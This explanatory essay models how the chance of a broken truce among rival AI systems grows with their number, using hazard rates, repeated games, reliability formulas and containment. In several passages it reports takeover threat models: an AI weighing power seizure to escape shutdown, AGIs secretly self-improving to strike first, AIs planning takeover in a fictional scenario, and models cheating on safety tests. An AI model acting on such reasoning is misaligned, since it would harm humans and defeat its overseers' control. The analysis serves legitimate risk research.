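# How the Risk of a Broken Truce Grows with the Number of Powerful Rival Agents

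## What the truce is and how a hazard rate works

A truce among rival agents is an agreement not to attack one another or harm humans, with no higher authority to enforce it. The agents might be states, but much of the recent interest comes from people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because several developers are building powerful systems at once and those systems may have different goals. If a single breach can do enough damage, the truce lasts only as long as every member keeps to it. Researchers can use probability theory to estimate how long it is likely to last, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyze the reasons a member has to keep to it.

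A truce might involve five AI systems from five different developers, each able to do grave damage on its own, say by releasing an engineered virus or wrecking the data centres that the other four run on. They agree to leave one another and humans alone. No court or police force has authority over them, so if one breaks the agreement, the only response comes from the other four and from whatever humans can still manage. Any breach counts as a defection, even an unintended one.

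Five AI systems could go to war on behalf of rival developers even if each system were perfectly loyal to its owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. It points out that aligning each AI with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

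The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a truce in a fictional scenario, which opens with three American companies about a month apart in the AI race and a Chinese one more than six months behind. Towards the end, three AI systems agree that two of them, which care little for Earth, will leave it to the third and take three quarters of the rest of the universe between them. To enforce the deal, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the deal depends on inspectors and on switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. It "could break down at any time", and two of the three systems stand ready to return to their plans for a takeover. The truce is this period of about a year, because once Consensus-1 is running, something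 like a higher authority exists. The story isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it suggests that a truce might only have to last until something better replaces it, and a truce is much more likely to survive a year than to last forever.

### Three routes to defection

An agent can defect because it expects to gain, because it has misjudged the situation, or because of a failure that nobody chose. Nuclear analysts have long used this division. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies it to war between the United States and Russia. In a deliberate first attack, a state decides to strike based on accurate information. In an inadvertent one, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, the safeguards fail and a weapon goes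 off without an order from the leaders.

All three apply to the five AI systems. One of them might calculate that seizing the others' computers is better than sharing the world with them. It might mistake a rival's routine software update for the start of an attack and strike first. Or a pathogen it keeps as a deterrent might leak from a laboratory.

A remedy for one route can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Deterrence, the threat of retaliation, works on an agent that is weighing gains and losses. It does much less to restrain a government that believes a false alarm, because that government thinks deterrence has already failed. According to Barrett and colleagues, past false alarms came from weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. A government has at most half an hour to decide whether to believe an alarm about a missile from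 another continent, and almost no time if the missile comes from a submarine close to the coast. It can wait until both satellites and radar indicate an attack, which rules out more false alarms but uses up some of that time, or it can act on either alone.

Barrett and colleagues tested two remedies, moving each side's missile submarines further from the other's borders and lowering the level of alert for part of the time. Both reduced the risk of inadvertent war in their model, but the researchers would not recommend either until someone had checked its effect on intentional war. A force that is slower to fire by mistake may also be slower to fire back. Accidents require a third kind of work, on locks, testing and control over one's own subsystems, and an agent can do most of that without its rivals' help.

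In simulations, AI models have already reached all-out nuclear war both by choice and by accident. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small probability that the program would replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less aggressive option that the program changed to all-out war.

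Those lower rungs were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, so deliberate choices had taken the agents nearly all the way before the accidents happened. The routes are separate in principle, but an agent already at the brink has less margin for error. Misjudgement was also common in the games, though in the cases Payne dwells on it looked more like complacency than false alarm. In one, Claude was far ahead with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

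None of this gives a rate at which AI systems would break a truce. The games had two players, started during a crisis rather than in peacetime, and used an accident rate chosen by the designer.

### The hazard rate of one agent

Estimating how long a truce might last requires a number for how prone each member is to defect. The usual choice is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. λ (lambda) is the hazard rate for one agent's defection. If λ is 1% a year, an agent that has kept the truce until today has about a 1% chance of breaking it, by any of the three routes, within the next twelve months.

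Getting from there to longer periods takes one step of algebra. Cut a stretch of t years into n equal slices. An agent that has kept the truce so far defects in the next slice with a probability of about λt/n, so it gets through that slice with probability 1 − λt/n and through all n of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices become thinner, this expression approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance that the agent has not defected by time t, and e is the constant 2.718…

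If λ is 1% a year, the probability that the agent is still keeping the truce is 90% after 10 years, 61% after 50 years and 37% after 100 years. It reaches 50% at about 69 years. Because the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has kept the truce for 50 years is as likely to break it in the next 50 years as it was in the first 50. This may not hold for real agents, which can learn, decay or acquire new weapons, so a more general form of the formula lets the hazard rate change over time.

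In the general form, λ can change from moment to moment. The probability of survival is then e raised to minus the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the hazard over the whole period (on a graph, the area under the curve). The model of inadvertent war by Barrett and colleagues has a hazard that varies in this way. Their main case adds the rate of mistaken launches in calm times to the rate during crises. A variant assumes that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, so only crises contribute. A λ of 1% a year could likewise be an average over quiet decades and a few very dangerous weeks.

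Cumulative hazard is not a probability and can exceed 1. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which applies the same formula to the risk of an AI catastrophe, starts from a judgement that the risk is 75%. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of log 4, or about 1.39. Halving the hazard throughout reduces the cumulative hazard to log 2, but it reduces the risk only to 50%, not to 37.5%. When an agent is very likely to defect eventually, even large improvements in its reliability reduce the risk less than one would expect. When λt is small, halving the hazard roughly halves the risk.

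An agent has a chance of never defecting only if its cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives this condition for the survival of civilisation, and the same mathematics applies to an agent's good behaviour. A constant positive λ, however small, adds up to infinity, so the agent eventually defects, and if one defection is enough to end the truce, the truce ends too. The paper's example is a world that stops developing while some danger remains. Its hazard stays positive forever, so its long-run survival is impossible.

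It isn't quite enough for the hazard to keep falling, either. It has to fall fast enough. Here are three agents that all start at 1% a year:

| Path of the hazard rate | No defection after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Halves every 10 years | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t), with t in years | 98% | 96% | 95% | 0% |

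The last agent is certain to defect eventually, but it is the safest of the three for roughly the first 1.8 million years. So a planner can learn almost nothing useful from the fact that a truce must eventually fail. An agent with a constant hazard of 1% a year poses a 1% risk to a truce that has to hold for one year while someone builds an enforcer, but it is certain to break a settlement meant to be permanent.

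Over a short horizon, an event needs a larger hazard to become likely. Payne reports that 86% of the simulated crises included at least one accident. The games averaged about sixteen turns, so a chance of around one in eight per turn is enough to produce that figure. When several agents share one truce, the separate hazards also combine, in the simplest case by addition.

### Why an agent might keep its word

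A hazard rate describes how often an agent defects, but not why. The standard tool for analyzing deliberate defection is the repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Each period, an agent can keep the truce or attack. An agent gains more in the current period by attacking a trusting rival than by keeping the truce, but the attack puts all later periods of peace at risk.

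The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. An agent with δ = 0.9 values a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any doubt that there will be a next period. In laboratory versions of the game, δ is usually the probability that another round follows.

The harshest response to defection is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use it to find the least patience that can sustain cooperation between two players. Let a period of mutual peace be worth 1 to each and a period of mutual conflict 0. Attacking while the other side keeps the peace is worth 1 + g, so g is the extra gain from defecting alone. Against a grim-trigger opponent,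 keeping the peace forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Attacking brings 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Peace is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

If g is 3, a surprise attack is worth four periods of peace, and the agent needs a δ of at least 0.75 to keep the truce. At δ = 0.8, continued peace is worth five periods, so the agent holds back, but at δ = 0.7 it is worth only about 3.3, so the agent attacks. If an attack were worth a hundred periods of peace, g would be 99 and δ would have to be at least 0.99. The formula also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, which a sufficiently powerful attacker would try to prevent.

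Meeting the condition makes peace possible but doesn't make it likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments in which 2,415 people played games of this kind. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the opening round where the condition held, compared with 14% where it failed. So patience matters a good deal. Many players defected even when mutual cooperation was a stable option, partly because of strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the other side will cooperate. A player who keeps the peace alone takes a loss, and the formula doesn't include the size of that loss.

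The theory of cooperation connects loosely to the hazard rate. As long as δ stays above g/(1 + g) and the agent trusts the others to cooperate, the deliberate part of its λ can be close to zero. The remaining deliberate risk is largely the chance per year that something changes the agent's incentives. For example, a new weapon could raise g, or the agent could stop caring about next year because it expects its owner to shut it down. Mistakes and accidents make up the rest of λ, and more patience doesn't remove them. Grim trigger makes them more harmful, because an accident then leads to the same endless conflict as a betrayal.

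People who have thought about such truces disagree about how the number of members affects them. Some think more rivals make a breakdown inevitable, because each additional agent brings another chance of defection. Others think rivals can stop a lone defector. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who argue that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one, lean toward this second view, but they grant that lasting conflict among the AIs could change the answer. A third view is that the number of parties must fall, through merger, agreement or conquest, until few enough are left for the peace to hold.

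## The view that more rivals make a breakdown inevitable

People made this argument about nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. At the end of 1960, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". He thought the motives didn't matter because the conclusion was statistical. Without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, he expected China and several other states to have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs to go off within ten.

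China tested a bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since Snow spoke. This isn't a clean test of his forecast, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all but underground nuclear tests. More importantly, Snow had no estimate of how often a nuclear-armed state has a disaster. His reasoning implies that the risk rises as more states get the bomb, but it doesn't show how fast. Calculating that requires a hazard rate for each agent and a rule for combining them.

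### How separate chances combine

Suppose that each of N agents has a probability p of defecting in a given year. One agent keeps the truce for the year with probability 1 − p. If the agents behave independently, all N of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one defects is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this comes to 4.9% for five agents, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

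Hazard rates make the rule even simpler. One agent gets to time t without defecting with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying N of these together gives e^(−Nλt), which is the survival formula for a single agent with a hazard rate N times as large. So the aggregate hazard, the hazard rate for the truce as a whole, is

H = Nλ

Here is what that means for agents that each have a hazard rate of 1% a year:

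| Number of agents | Aggregate hazard per year | Truce still intact after 50 years | Time until a breakdown is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 61% | 69 years |
| 2 | 2% | 37% | 35 years |
| 5 | 5% | 8% | 14 years |
| 10 | 10% | 0.7% | 7 years |

Each of the ten agents in the last row has the same 61% chance of behaving for 50 years as the single agent in the first row, but the chance that all ten will is less than 1%.

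Engineers use the same formula for a series system, a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the assumptions that the parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole system. For a truce, the second assumption means that the least cooperative member determines the outcome for everyone, which is called a weakest-link structure. H = Nλ also assumes that every agent has the same hazard rate and that this rate doesn't change when more agents join.

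The assumption of equal hazards is only a convenience, but this view depends on the other assumptions, and people who reject it usually reject one of them. For example, a single cause might make many agents defect together, or the other members might stop a defector before the truce ends.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the table shows that adding agents makes a breakdown come sooner, not that it makes one inevitable. With a constant hazard rate, a truce between two agents is already certain to fail eventually, and so is the good behaviour of one agent alone. Going from two agents to ten cuts the average life of the truce from 50 years to 10.

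### When some agents are worse than others

The agents' hazard rates can be added together even if the agents differ. Auburn University's *Dynamic Models*, a set of course notes on reliability, includes an exercise to prove this for parts with different constant failure rates. The average time to the first failure is 1 divided by the sum of the rates.

If one agent in a group of five has a hazard rate of 4% a year and the other four have 0.25% each, the total hazard rate H is 5%, the same as for five agents at 1%. Halving the hazard of all four safer agents lowers H to 4.5% and raises the chance of a 50-year truce from 8% to 11%. Halving the riskier agent's hazard instead lowers H to 3% and raises the chance to 22%. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point helps equally whichever agent it comes from, but the safer agents have very little hazard left to cut. An agent's chance of being the first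 to defect is its share of H, so if the truce breaks under the original rates, there is an 80% chance that the riskier agent broke it.

AI systems can differ by more than this, at least in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security startup Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, covers four models released within a week of one another in November 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Cheating on a task is very different from breaking a truce, and a model that does one more often may not do the other more often. But if four agents had hazard rates in those proportions, the most dangerous would account for 65% of the total, and making the two safest perfectly safe would remove about 7%.

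This weakens the simple version of the view, because the number of agents alone is a poor guide to the danger. Twenty agents at 0.25% each are no riskier than the group of five above. A better version would be that a larger group is more likely to contain a reckless agent, and nobody can be sure in advance which agents are reckless. If one agent in ten is reckless, a group of two has a 19% chance of including at least one, a group of five 41% and a group of ten 65%.

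### Risk between pairs

Some dangers exist only between agents: two might want the same data centre, or one might misread the other's troop movements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades can cause groups of AI agents to fail even when no single agent is at fault. It therefore advises companies to test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its safety tests alone. The advice concerns commercial systems, but rivals under a truce can misunderstand one another in at least as many ways.

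N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each agent can pair with N − 1 others and counting this way includes every pair twice. If μ (mu) is the hazard rate for one pair, then

H = μN(N − 1)/2

Two agents make one pair, five make 10 and ten make 45, so doubling a large group roughly quadruples the risk from pairs. Suppose μ is 0.1% a year, a tenth of the individual hazard in the table. The chance that the truce lasts 50 years is then 95% with two agents, 61% with five and 11% with ten. With 21 agents, the risk from pairs equals the risk from individuals at 1% each, and with more agents it is larger. A real group would have both kinds of risk, so its total hazard would be the sum of the two.

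The formula assumes that every agent deals with every other. If each of ten agents dealt with only three others, there would be 15 risky pairs instead of 45, and the risk would again grow in proportion to the number of agents. States have border disputes only with their neighbors, but it is harder to see what would limit contact between AI systems that share the internet.

### When the number keeps growing

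A constant hazard rate leaves out the possibility that agents get better at keeping their word. Suppose instead that each agent's hazard rate falls quickly, as a/(1 + t)², where a is the starting rate and t is the time in years. The hazard rate then adds up to a over all future time, so an agent that starts at 1% a year has about a 99% chance of never defecting, and five such agents have about a 95% chance of keeping their truce forever.

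Now let the number of agents grow as N₀(1 + t), where N₀ is the number at the start. With N₀ = 5, five new agents join every year. The aggregate hazard becomes

H(t) = N₀(1 + t) × a/(1 + t)² = aN₀/(1 + t)

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, confirms that failure rates in a series system add up whatever pattern they follow over time. The cumulative hazard is aN₀ times the natural logarithm of 1 + t, which grows without limit. The probability that the truce lasts until time t is therefore

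S(t) = (1 + t)^(−aN₀)

and this falls to zero. Each agent on its own would probably never have defected, yet the truce is certain to end. Here the growth in numbers really does make the breakdown inevitable, which a larger but fixed number of the same agents would not.

A breakdown may take an extremely long time, though. With five agents at the start and a = 1%, the truce has an 82% chance of lasting 50 years and a 79% chance of lasting 100. The chance doesn't fall to 50% for about a million years, by which time there would be more than five million agents. If a is 10%, the chance of lasting 50 years is 14%.

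These figures also assume that an agent joining in year 40 is already as reliable as the founders are by then. If every newcomer starts at the initial hazard a and improves only with its own experience, the group always includes some beginners. With a = 1% and five new agents a year, the aggregate hazard stays close to 5% a year, and the chance of a 50-year truce drops from 82% to about 10%. The truce then depends far more on how quickly newcomers become as reliable as the founders than on how reliable the founders are.

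### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

A similar calculation comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilisation can last once many of its members are able to destroy it. The model has two parameters. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that can end civilisation, and P is the chance per year that any one of them does. P covers every cause, from hatred to incompetence and badly designed safeguards. The entities act independently and the first attack is always fatal, so the probability that civilisation survives for y years is

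C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the formula for N agents, applied to y years instead of one. When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years. The average is always less than 1/(EP). If a thousand times as many people get the technology, each of them has to be a thousand times less likely to use it to keep the risk the same.

| Entities able to end civilisation | Chance per year for each | Median survival |
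|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 700 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 700 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 years |

Sotos put E at about 2 for the present, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and expected biotechnology to raise it. To gauge the rise, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers had more than 1.5 million authors, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five. He thought a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year, the risk of civilisation ending within ten years would be 1%. If E also keeps growing by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

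AI systems able to cause such a disaster would also count towards E. Better defences would reduce E, but Sotos doubted that they could keep it at zero for long. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, civilisation could stay exposed for a million years.

The model's weak point is P, because nothing in the paper measures how likely anyone with the skills is to use them. The author counts give only a rough idea of how many people might one day have those skills. With a million entities, raising P from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million shortens the median from 700 years to about eight months. So the model is more useful for working out how safe each entity has to be than for predicting when civilisation will end.

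Sotos also argues that if P varies around a given average, survival can only get worse. That is right if the entities differ from one another, since in the extreme case one person determined to end the world is enough, however harmless everyone else is. But it is wrong if they all share the same unknown rate. Suppose the total hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, for an average of 1%. The chance of surviving a century is then 53%, compared with 37% if the hazard is known to be 1%. Someone who is unsure how trustworthy rival agents are should therefore be more hopeful about a long truce than the average rate alone would justify.

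### Whether the first attacker wins

The formulas so far don't explain why an agent would attack on purpose, or why one attack should be enough. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay posted on an AI safety forum in 2024, addresses both points. It starts from the hopeful assumption that developers learn to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, that obeys whoever controls it. In its scenario, progress is gradual, so no group gets far enough ahead to stop the others safely, since sabotage might fail or set off a nuclear war. AGIs therefore spread, and each can make itself more intelligent.

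The essay argues that someone will eventually order an AGI to hide, build its own factories and improve itself until it has a weapon that will work, and that whoever does this first will probably win. It describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. The players also face this dilemma only once. In a repeated game, the main reason for restraint is the threat of permanent retaliation, known as a grim trigger, but that threat does not deter an attacker that leaves nobody able to retaliate.

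But in a true prisoner's dilemma played once, rational players attack whether there are two of them or twenty. The essay's concern about growing numbers makes more sense as an argument about hazard rates. Most people in control of an AGI would prefer peace, but a few would not, and every additional AGI is another chance for one of those few to have control. Game theory adds a reason to think that one such person would be enough to cause a breakdown.

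After discussion with readers, the author added that humanity might survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, "but not indefinitely", unless the AGIs invent new ways to coordinate. The essay itself mentions that the nuclear standoff has held so far with nine participants.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works through a case that bears on whether an attack is worthwhile when the attacker would probably win. In it, two states have agreed not to race each other to advanced AI. The paper assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that racing brings at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. The 10% figure draws on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%, and adds an allowance for lesser disasters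 such as a great-power war.

On those assumptions, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 74%. If cooperation is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, defecting is worth 0.9 × 1.5 times the chance of winning, which exceeds 1 only when that chance is above about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold falls to about 56%. Whether the essay's claim gives a rational agent a reason to attack therefore depends on how much more it values having everything than having a share. A leader who cares little about catastrophe, or is overconfident about winning, is more likely to attack.

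### Well-meaning agents who get it wrong

Adding agents can increase the danger even if all of them want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that spraying would do more harm than good, but the other disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. Under a truce, the equivalent might be an AI system that disables a rival's laboratory because it believes the laboratory is about to cause a disaster.

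In the model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If p is the probability that one agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before. When the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The action then goes ahead about 50% of the time with four agents and 82% with ten. Here p applies to one decision rather than one year, so the risk to a truce would also depend on how often such decisions came up.

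However, Bostrom and colleagues explain why rational agents wouldn't behave like this. An agent's choice makes a difference only if none of the others act. In that case, the others must all have formed a lower opinion of the idea, which is evidence against it. A sensible agent takes this into account and demands a higher estimate of the idea's value as the group gets larger. In one version of the model, an agent alone would act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. Agents don't need to communicate to adjust their thresholds. If they can communicate, they could also hold a vote, and even a rule that only the tallest agent may decide removes most of the harm.

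The correction can almost cancel the effect of adding agents. Suppose that an action is equally likely to be good or bad, that mistakes in either direction are equally costly, and that each agent has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. If the action is bad and fifteen agents each follow their own evidence, the chance that someone takes it is 99%. Rational agents with favourable evidence would act only about 15% of the time. The chance that someone takes the bad action is then 43%, almost the same as with two agents, and it stays above 42% however many there are. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N still holds, but p falls as N rises.

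Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do this in practice, since it requires a lot of calculation and similar starting beliefs. Advanced AI systems might do better. A more serious objection is that the correction works only for agents who are trying to serve the common good and might be mistaken about it. A rival that would truly gain from a surprise attack isn't mistaken, so learning that everyone else thinks the attack is a bad idea gives it no reason to stop.

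Selfish agents may still have reason to make the correction. Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions, where selfish bidders lower their bids because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated the prize most. Similarly, a selfish agent that thinks it has found a winning attack should wonder why equally capable rivals haven't tried it. That doubt may prevent attacks that would have failed, but it won't prevent accidents or attacks that would succeed.

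Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a selfish AI would gain by seizing power. The AI collects a reward at every step until humans shut it down. If it values a reward at the next step 99% as much as one now, and has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward. Taking over removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 steps, minus any losses from the fight. The AI therefore gains by attacking unless it would lose more than about 49 steps of reward in the fight. When attacking would benefit the AI, there is no stable peace, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first.

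That result covers one AI and one human authority. For several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that if even one of them would lose nothing by trying to seize power, it could start a conflict that draws in the rest. If this is true, every additional rival has to pass the same test, as in the weakest-link structure. But the calculation assumes that an attempt to seize power always succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing, it would need more than a 51% chance of success even if it lost nothing in the fighting, and rivals able to stop it would make that chance harder to reach.

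## The view that rivals can stop a lone defector

Rival agents can interfere with a defector, whereas the parts of a machine can't do anything when another part breaks. If one of ten AI systems starts to build a weapon, the other nine may notice and try to stop it, because the weapon threatens them too. Every new member of a truce is therefore both a possible defector and a possible guard. People who think rivals can stop a lone defector believe the extra guards usually matter more than the extra defectors.

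In a world with a hundred AI systems of similar strength, any one of them might be able to destroy everything if nobody interfered, but the other 99 would oppose it, possibly for entirely selfish reasons. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a short post on the blog Continuations, applies this idea to artificial superintelligences (ASIs), systems far more capable than humans. Even an ASI that cares nothing for people might avoid gathering too many resources, because a visible bid for domination could lead its rivals to destroy it.

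The post concedes that the ASIs might instead gang up on humanity. Even if they don't, they may not enforce the truce equally for humans and AIs. An AI has an obvious interest in stopping an attack on AIs like itself, but much less interest in stopping one whose only victims are human, though the truce is supposed to prevent both.

### Whether a friendly minority is enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the protective view with an example. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others and rules alone, it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AGIs survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned, so humans will have some powerful advocates. Humans might also find allies among the other AGIs, as small states do when they join coalitions.

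How much safer this makes humanity depends on how many aligned AGIs it would take to protect it. With ten AGIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, a 26% chance that at least two are, and a 7% chance that at least three are. Ten AGIs are therefore safer than a single ruler if one or two aligned AGIs could protect humanity, but less safe if it would take three.

In a very large population, the aligned share will be very close to 10%, so humanity is almost certainly safe if an aligned 5% can protect it and almost certainly lost if protection would take 20%. With a single ruler, the chance of safety is 10% in both cases. The example therefore supports the protective view only with a further assumption about power, that a small minority can restrain a large majority.

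Humanity would also need the AGIs to avoid lasting wars, because humans might be the civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that such wars could overturn their case.

### How containment changes the hazard rate

Containment means stopping a defection before it ends the truce, and q is the probability that it succeeds. In a short time dt, the chance that one of N agents defects is about Nλ dt. Only a fraction 1 − q of those defections escape containment, so the aggregate hazard is

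H = Nλ(1 − q)

If q is zero, this is the old formula, H = Nλ. If q is 90%, ten agents that each have a hazard rate of 1% a year have an aggregate hazard of 1% a year, the same as one unwatched agent. The formula assumes that a stopped defector returns to the truce or a similar agent replaces it, so N stays the same. It also assumes that the agreement survives undamaged, which depends partly on the penalties for a breach.

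The number of agents affects q as well. Suppose that each of the other N − 1 agents has a probability r of stopping a defector, independently of the rest. The defection escapes only if all of them fail, so

1 − q = (1 − r)^(N−1)

An r of 0.3 could mean that a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the defection, a 75% chance of being willing to act and a 50% chance of succeeding if it acts.

But r may not stay the same as the group grows. Stopping a defector is risky and everyone benefits from it, so each agent would prefer to leave the job to somebody else. An agent with a fixed budget for spying also learns less about each rival when it has more of them to watch. One way to represent this dilution is to set r = 0.6/(N − 1), so that the total effort stays the same however many agents share it. With λ at 1% a year, the two assumptions lead to very different results:

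| Number of agents | H with no containment | H if each rival has a 30% chance of stopping a defector | H if effort is diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.47% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

A truce among ten agents has an 82% chance of lasting 50 years if each guard keeps its full 30% chance of stopping a defector, but only a 7% chance if the guards' effort is diluted. Guards help in either case, since the chance without any containment is 0.7%. But ten agents are safer than two only if the guards' effort is not diluted.

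A larger group is safer only if 1 − q, the share of defections that escape, falls faster than 1/N. Going from two agents to ten multiplies the number of possible defectors by five, so the share must fall to less than a fifth of what it was. If it is 40% with two agents, it must be below 8% with ten. In the diluted example, it rises to 54% instead.

Even with a constant r, adding agents can increase the risk at first. Adding one agent to a group of N multiplies the hazard by (1 − r)(N + 1)/N, so the hazard falls only if N is greater than (1 − r)/r. With r at 0.3 that threshold is 2.3, so a third member raises the hazard slightly and a fourth lowers it. With r at 0.1 the threshold is 9. The aggregate hazard then climbs to 3.9% with nine agents, and a growing group would be at greater risk than a pair until it had 27 members.

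The assumption that guards fail independently also favours the protective view, because one feature of an attack can defeat all of them. Suppose that 10% of defections use a method that nobody can stop, such as a weapon with no known defence, and that each rival has a 30% chance of stopping any other defection. H is then about 1.5% with two agents and 1.4% with ten, but 2% with twenty and 5% with fifty. Without the unstoppable attacks, it would be only 0.02% with twenty. Once the group is large, adding members gives almost no further protection against stoppable attacks but keeps raising the risk of an unstoppable one. The protective view is therefore most plausible for groups of moderate size, unless every kind of attack can be stopped.

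### When one defector is not enough

A different way for numbers to protect is for the truce to survive any single defection, whatever the defector does, and break only if several agents defect. With ten agents that each have a 1% chance of defecting in a year, the chances are:

| Defectors needed to break the truce | Chance that at least this many defect in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.43% |
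| 3 | 0.011% |

If breaking the truce takes two defectors instead of one, the risk falls by a factor of about 22. Realistic improvements in the agents' own reliability would probably not reduce it as much. These figures depend heavily on the agents defecting independently, since a single cause that made several defect together would remove most of the benefit.

These figures also count two defections in the same year as a joint attack, even if they happen months apart. If the group can deal with a defector and recover within a month, only a second defection during that month is dangerous. The ten agents together produce a first defection at a rate of 10% a year, and the chance that one of the other nine follows within a month is about 0.75%, so the hazard is about 0.075% a year. A truce that recovers quickly from a small breach can therefore be much safer than one in which every agent is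 slightly more honest.

Whether this protection survives as the group grows depends on whether the number of defectors needed to break the truce grows too. If three defectors are always enough, the risk rises from 0.011% with ten agents to 7.9% with a hundred. If it takes 30% of the members, thirty agents in a group of a hundred would have to defect, and the chance of that many defecting independently is practically zero.

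Making an engineered virus that kills everyone takes a fixed number of agents, possibly one, however many potential victims there are. Seizing most of the world's computing power is more like winning a vote or a conventional war, where the attackers need some share of the total strength. The idea that 99 AIs could resist the hundredth applies mostly to this kind of conquest, so a truce can be well protected against conquest and still have almost no protection against destruction.

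### How strong the guards have to be

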